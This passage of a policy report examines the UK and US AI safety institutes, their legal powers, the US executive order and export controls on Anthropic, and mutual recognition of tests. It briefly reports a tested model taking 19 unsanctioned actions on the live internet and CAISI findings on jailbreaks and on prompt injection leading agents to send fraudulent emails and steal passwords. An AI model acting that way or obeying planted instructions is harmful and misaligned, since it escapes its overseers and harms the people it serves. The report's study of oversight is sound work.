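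The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, summarising Politico, adds a warning that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If that is right, a regulator that waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late.

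Burnham responded the same day before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. He called for international agreement on four principles:

- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks;
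- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He announced no power to require either. A company that declined the offer in December 2026 would therefore have been in the same legal position as Anthropic in September.

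The letter still had more effect than most technical advice. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. But a cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions' services the week before, and he believed the attackers had used AI, so it is hard to know how much of his response was due to AISI rather than the attack.

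### Should AISI become a regulator?

The first argument for giving AISI legal powers is that it did not see some models in September. If companies had a legal duty to provide access, AISI would not have to depend on their goodwill, and a power to delay releases would give it time to finish its tests. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* made a similar argument in 2024, concluding that AISI's voluntary approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI systems were safe. ControlAI wants a regulator that would license the leading developers and prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised self-replication.

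A power to delay could also deter companies more than a small fine. If a developer expected to earn £1 million a day from a new model in Britain, a 30-day delay would postpone £30 million in sales. The developer would have good reason to submit the model early and answer questions quickly. But delays would also mean that British hospitals and companies got useful models later than those abroad.

The main argument against giving AISI enforcement powers is that developers tell a research partner more than they would tell a prosecutor. The OpenAI tests went well because the company handed over internal tools and explained how they worked. If the same officials could use that information to punish the company, its lawyers might insist on answering only the questions the law required. AISI might also find it harder to recruit, since researchers who want to study models might not want to write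 enforcement notices.

How much this matters depends on the quality of voluntary access. Suppose, using invented figures, that AISI finds 80 percent of the serious weaknesses in a model when the developer cooperates fully, but only 50 percent when the developer supplies the legal minimum. If developers volunteer nine models out of ten, AISI finds 0.9 × 80 = 72 percent of all serious weaknesses, compared with 50 percent under compulsion. Compulsion finds more only if companies volunteer fewer than 62.5 percent of their models. However, these averages count all models equally, and the models that companies hold back may be the most capable ones, as Mythos 5.1 probably was.

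Some developers may resent regulation less than this argument assumes. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation that included testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). A company that has asked for a law would find it hard to treat the government's evaluators as enemies once the law passes, though it may still object to the details.

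A stronger objection is that research and policing conflict. AISI needs to run risky experiments to learn what models can do, and it recorded the 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during testing. A regulator responsible for safe testing would have to ask whether those tests had adequate barriers, and AISI could not credibly investigate itself. It might also be slow to admit that a model it had approved was dangerous.

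The committee proposes making the regulator a separate body. This avoids the conflict, but the two bodies would compete for the few people who can evaluate advanced models. The regulator would probably have to rely on AISI's tests. Companies would then know that anything they showed AISI could reach the regulator, so AISI would still lose some of their trust.

Aviation offers a way to reduce that loss. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can by law enter a site, take evidence and question witnesses, but its purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines, and the law restricts how others may use some of the investigators' records. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to examine models without the power to punish their developers. It could also limit the use of what companies told AISI in confidence, and require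 AISI to alert the regulator only when a model posed a grave danger.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that compulsory access would need legislation, and suggest that AISI should depend less on testing models before release. It could help British testing companies meet common standards and study how to verify what developers and their agents do. They argue that AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. It could keep that role if it lost access again, but evaluators who rarely saw the newest models would gradually lose the expertise that makes others listen to them.

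None of these designs would fully protect AISI from a decision by the US government. Parliament can make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and it has more direct power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But if the US government used export controls to forbid a company from sharing a model, the company would have to break American law or keep the model off the British market. A British statute would help most against an informal request like the one in September, because the company could reply that British law required it to give AISI access.

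## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the network of institutes

Most leading AI developers are American, so the US government has more direct power over them than Britain does. But the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no more authority than the British institute. It tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot delay a release. In June 2026, other parts of the US government restricted two companies' models, apparently without relying on CAISI's tests.

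### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role, testing models and dealing with industry, seemed largely unchanged.

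Its mission changed more. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) quotes a further aim, US dominance of international AI standards. CAISI therefore has to measure American models impartially while promoting the industry that makes them.

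CAISI has no statute of its own. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also running CAISI.

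By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most documents about the centre's work still call it CAISI.

### What developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. These gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not provide for any public account of the tests. Both companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

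On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Meta was not among them, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American developer now took part. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies can join the tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

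NIST's announcement mentions no minimum time for testing, no notice period for leaving and no penalty for withholding a model. Because no law requires these tests, a developer that stopped sharing its models would probably face no legal consequence. CAISI could complain in public, but its duty of confidentiality might limit what it could reveal.

Developers still have reasons to take part. They learn about weaknesses early, and they may prefer a civilian tester to an intelligence agency. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

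### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's best-known public report, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 sets of tests, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

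The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.

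Lutnick used the report to warn Americans against relying on foreign AI. The report did not require DeepSeek to fix anything, and it did not stop American companies from using DeepSeek's models. The security results would help a company choosing a model, but the comparison also suited a government that wanted customers to buy American. Other researchers can repeat the public tests on the same weights, which is the best protection against bias, but they cannot repeat the private tests.

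### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

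Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The agencies in charge must consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI. Coverage depends only on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* contrasts this with Biden's order, which required developers of very large models to notify the government and share their safety test results but did not encourage them to hand over the models themselves. Officials can now see more of a model than before, but only if its developer agrees.

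The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not release the text or give a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is following the framework.

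The week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also made CAISI remove its May announcement of new agreements, but it continued testing internally.

By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told AP. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it influence and money. Both could happen, and if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to tell whether politics has affected its results.

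### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *License to Model Emerging US Rules Impact Global Access to Frontier AI* (HSF Kramer, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

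According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the evidence came from Amazon, one of the government's trusted partners. Amazon had reported a way around the safeguards that separated Fable, the public version, from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic said the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models.

Commerce let a few vetted users return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that, in return, Anthropic promised to deal with security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Commerce reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

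Those commitments have a stronger sanction behind them than any CAISI agreement, because breaking them could cost Anthropic its sales of both models again.

The government's legal position is less certain. Rozenshtein considers its authority plausible, while Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes doubts about whether export law can control the mere use of a model. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court settled the question. The executive order's clause on licensing would not have helped Anthropic much, because it limits only the order's own section on testing, not the export laws.

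The episode also makes cooperation look less voluntary, because a developer considering whether to refuse a government request now knows what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, but it objected to this becoming the normal procedure.

| Action in 2026 | Who decides | Effect on release | CAISI's role |
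|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | The developer | None | Tests the model |
| Executive Order 14409, June | The NSA's director, on which models it covers | None unless the developer takes part | Not mentioned |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | Commerce Department | Both models unavailable, then restored in stages | None reported |
| Request to OpenAI, June | The administration, with OpenAI's consent | Limited to approved partners at first | None reported |

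CAISI could still supply evidence for such decisions. It is part of the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the bureau among CAISI's partners. But no published rule requires Commerce to consult CAISI before restricting a model, or to act when CAISI finds a danger.

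### Government purchasing

The government can also refuse to buy a model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has worked with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, on ways to evaluate AI systems. If agencies bought only models that passed certain tests, developers who wanted federal contracts would have a reason to have their models tested.

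So far, the US government's clearest use of its purchasing power has been against a developer that kept a restriction many people would regard as a safety measure, rather than one that had failed safety tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. The government also planned to phase out Anthropic's tools over six months, and Anthropic went to court.

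### The international network

Governments agreed to connect their institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

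The network has no treaty, inspectors or sanctions. It cannot make a member run a test, publish a result or adopt a method, and it has no authority over developers.

Its joint tests have mainly examined the tests themselves:

| Exercise | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Knowledge, invented answers and language skills of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Small differences in method can change the scores |
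| First half of 2025 | Safeguards of two freely downloadable models in ten languages | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated grading |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of sensitive information, fraud and cyber tasks | Testers must read the steps an agent takes as well as its final result |

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP that an agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process. He said there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

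The American and British institutes have also tested unreleased models together. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of 40 cyber challenges, only four more than the best earlier model in the comparison. OpenAI released o1 before the institutes published their report.

### How the members' legal positions differ

The institutes can share methods easily, but they could not all respond in the same way to a bad result.

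| Institute | Legal basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Created by government decision in February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology | None of its own; Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines |
| South Korea | Opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate and order corrections |
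| Canada | Created by government decision in November 2024, inside the industry department | None |
| EU (AI Office) | A Commission decision of January 2024 and the AI Act | Can demand information and access, with fines for refusal |

South Korea's institute has the most secure legal position of the first three, because a government would need a new law to remove it from the statute. Even there, the maximum fine for defying the ministry's corrective order is 30 million won, about $20,000. The Canadian AI Safety Institute depends on ministers for funding. Global News (2026) reported that they gave it C$2 million on 3 December 2026 for research on cyber defence.

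Unlike the other institutes, the AI Office is also a regulator. If another institute sent it evidence that a developer had missed a serious risk, the Office could open an inquiry. Developers might therefore ask the other institutes not to pass on their results. This would be particularly awkward for CAISI, whose mission includes resisting foreign regulation of American companies.

### Should institutes accept one another's tests?

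A developer that wants to sell a model worldwide could face similar tests in several countries. Under mutual recognition, one institute would test the model and the others would accept the result. Ten institutes each running the same four tests would run 40 in total, but eight would be enough if one institute ran each test and a second repeated it as a check. Small institutes would benefit most, and fewer people would need access to an unreleased model.

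Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections. The OECD has estimated that this saves about €309 million a year. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes could make the same distinction. Japan, for example, could accept a British measurement without accepting Britain's view of how much risk is tolerable.

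They would first need common methods. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a cyberattack on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 percent. If another allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, it will expect

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Both results are correct, but a government that saw only one of them could badly misjudge the model. The institutes would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and whether to remove its safeguards. They would also have to repeat tests often, because a result for one version may not apply to the next.

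Secrecy is the harder problem because an institute has little reason to trust another's score if it cannot examine the questions. But institutes cannot publish instructions for making a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. The NSA's classified tests are an extreme case. Institutes could give approved foreign staff access to a secure room, or let a partner rerun a random sample of questions. Either arrangement would need the consent of the developer and perhaps of the US government, which temporarily stopped developers from sharing new models with Britain in September 2026.

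Governments have faced this problem when certifying computer security products. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement, but since 2014 it has generally covered only the less demanding levels of testing. Countries can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds. AI institutes would probably reach a similar compromise, accepting each other's results on ordinary safeguards but repeating the tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

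Relying on fewer tests also makes errors more serious. Suppose each institute used a different method and had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden fault. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one would find it would be 97 percent with ten institutes but only 51 percent with two. These figures are invented, and real institutes would share some blind spots. Mutual recognition should therefore cover routine measurements and leave institutes free to investigate in their own ways.

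Britain and the United States could try this first. Microsoft announced testing agreements with both countries' institutes in May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The institutes could divide the routine tests of one Microsoft model, repeat a sample of each other's work and publish how closely the scores matched. The White House would have to let CAISI publish again for this to happen.
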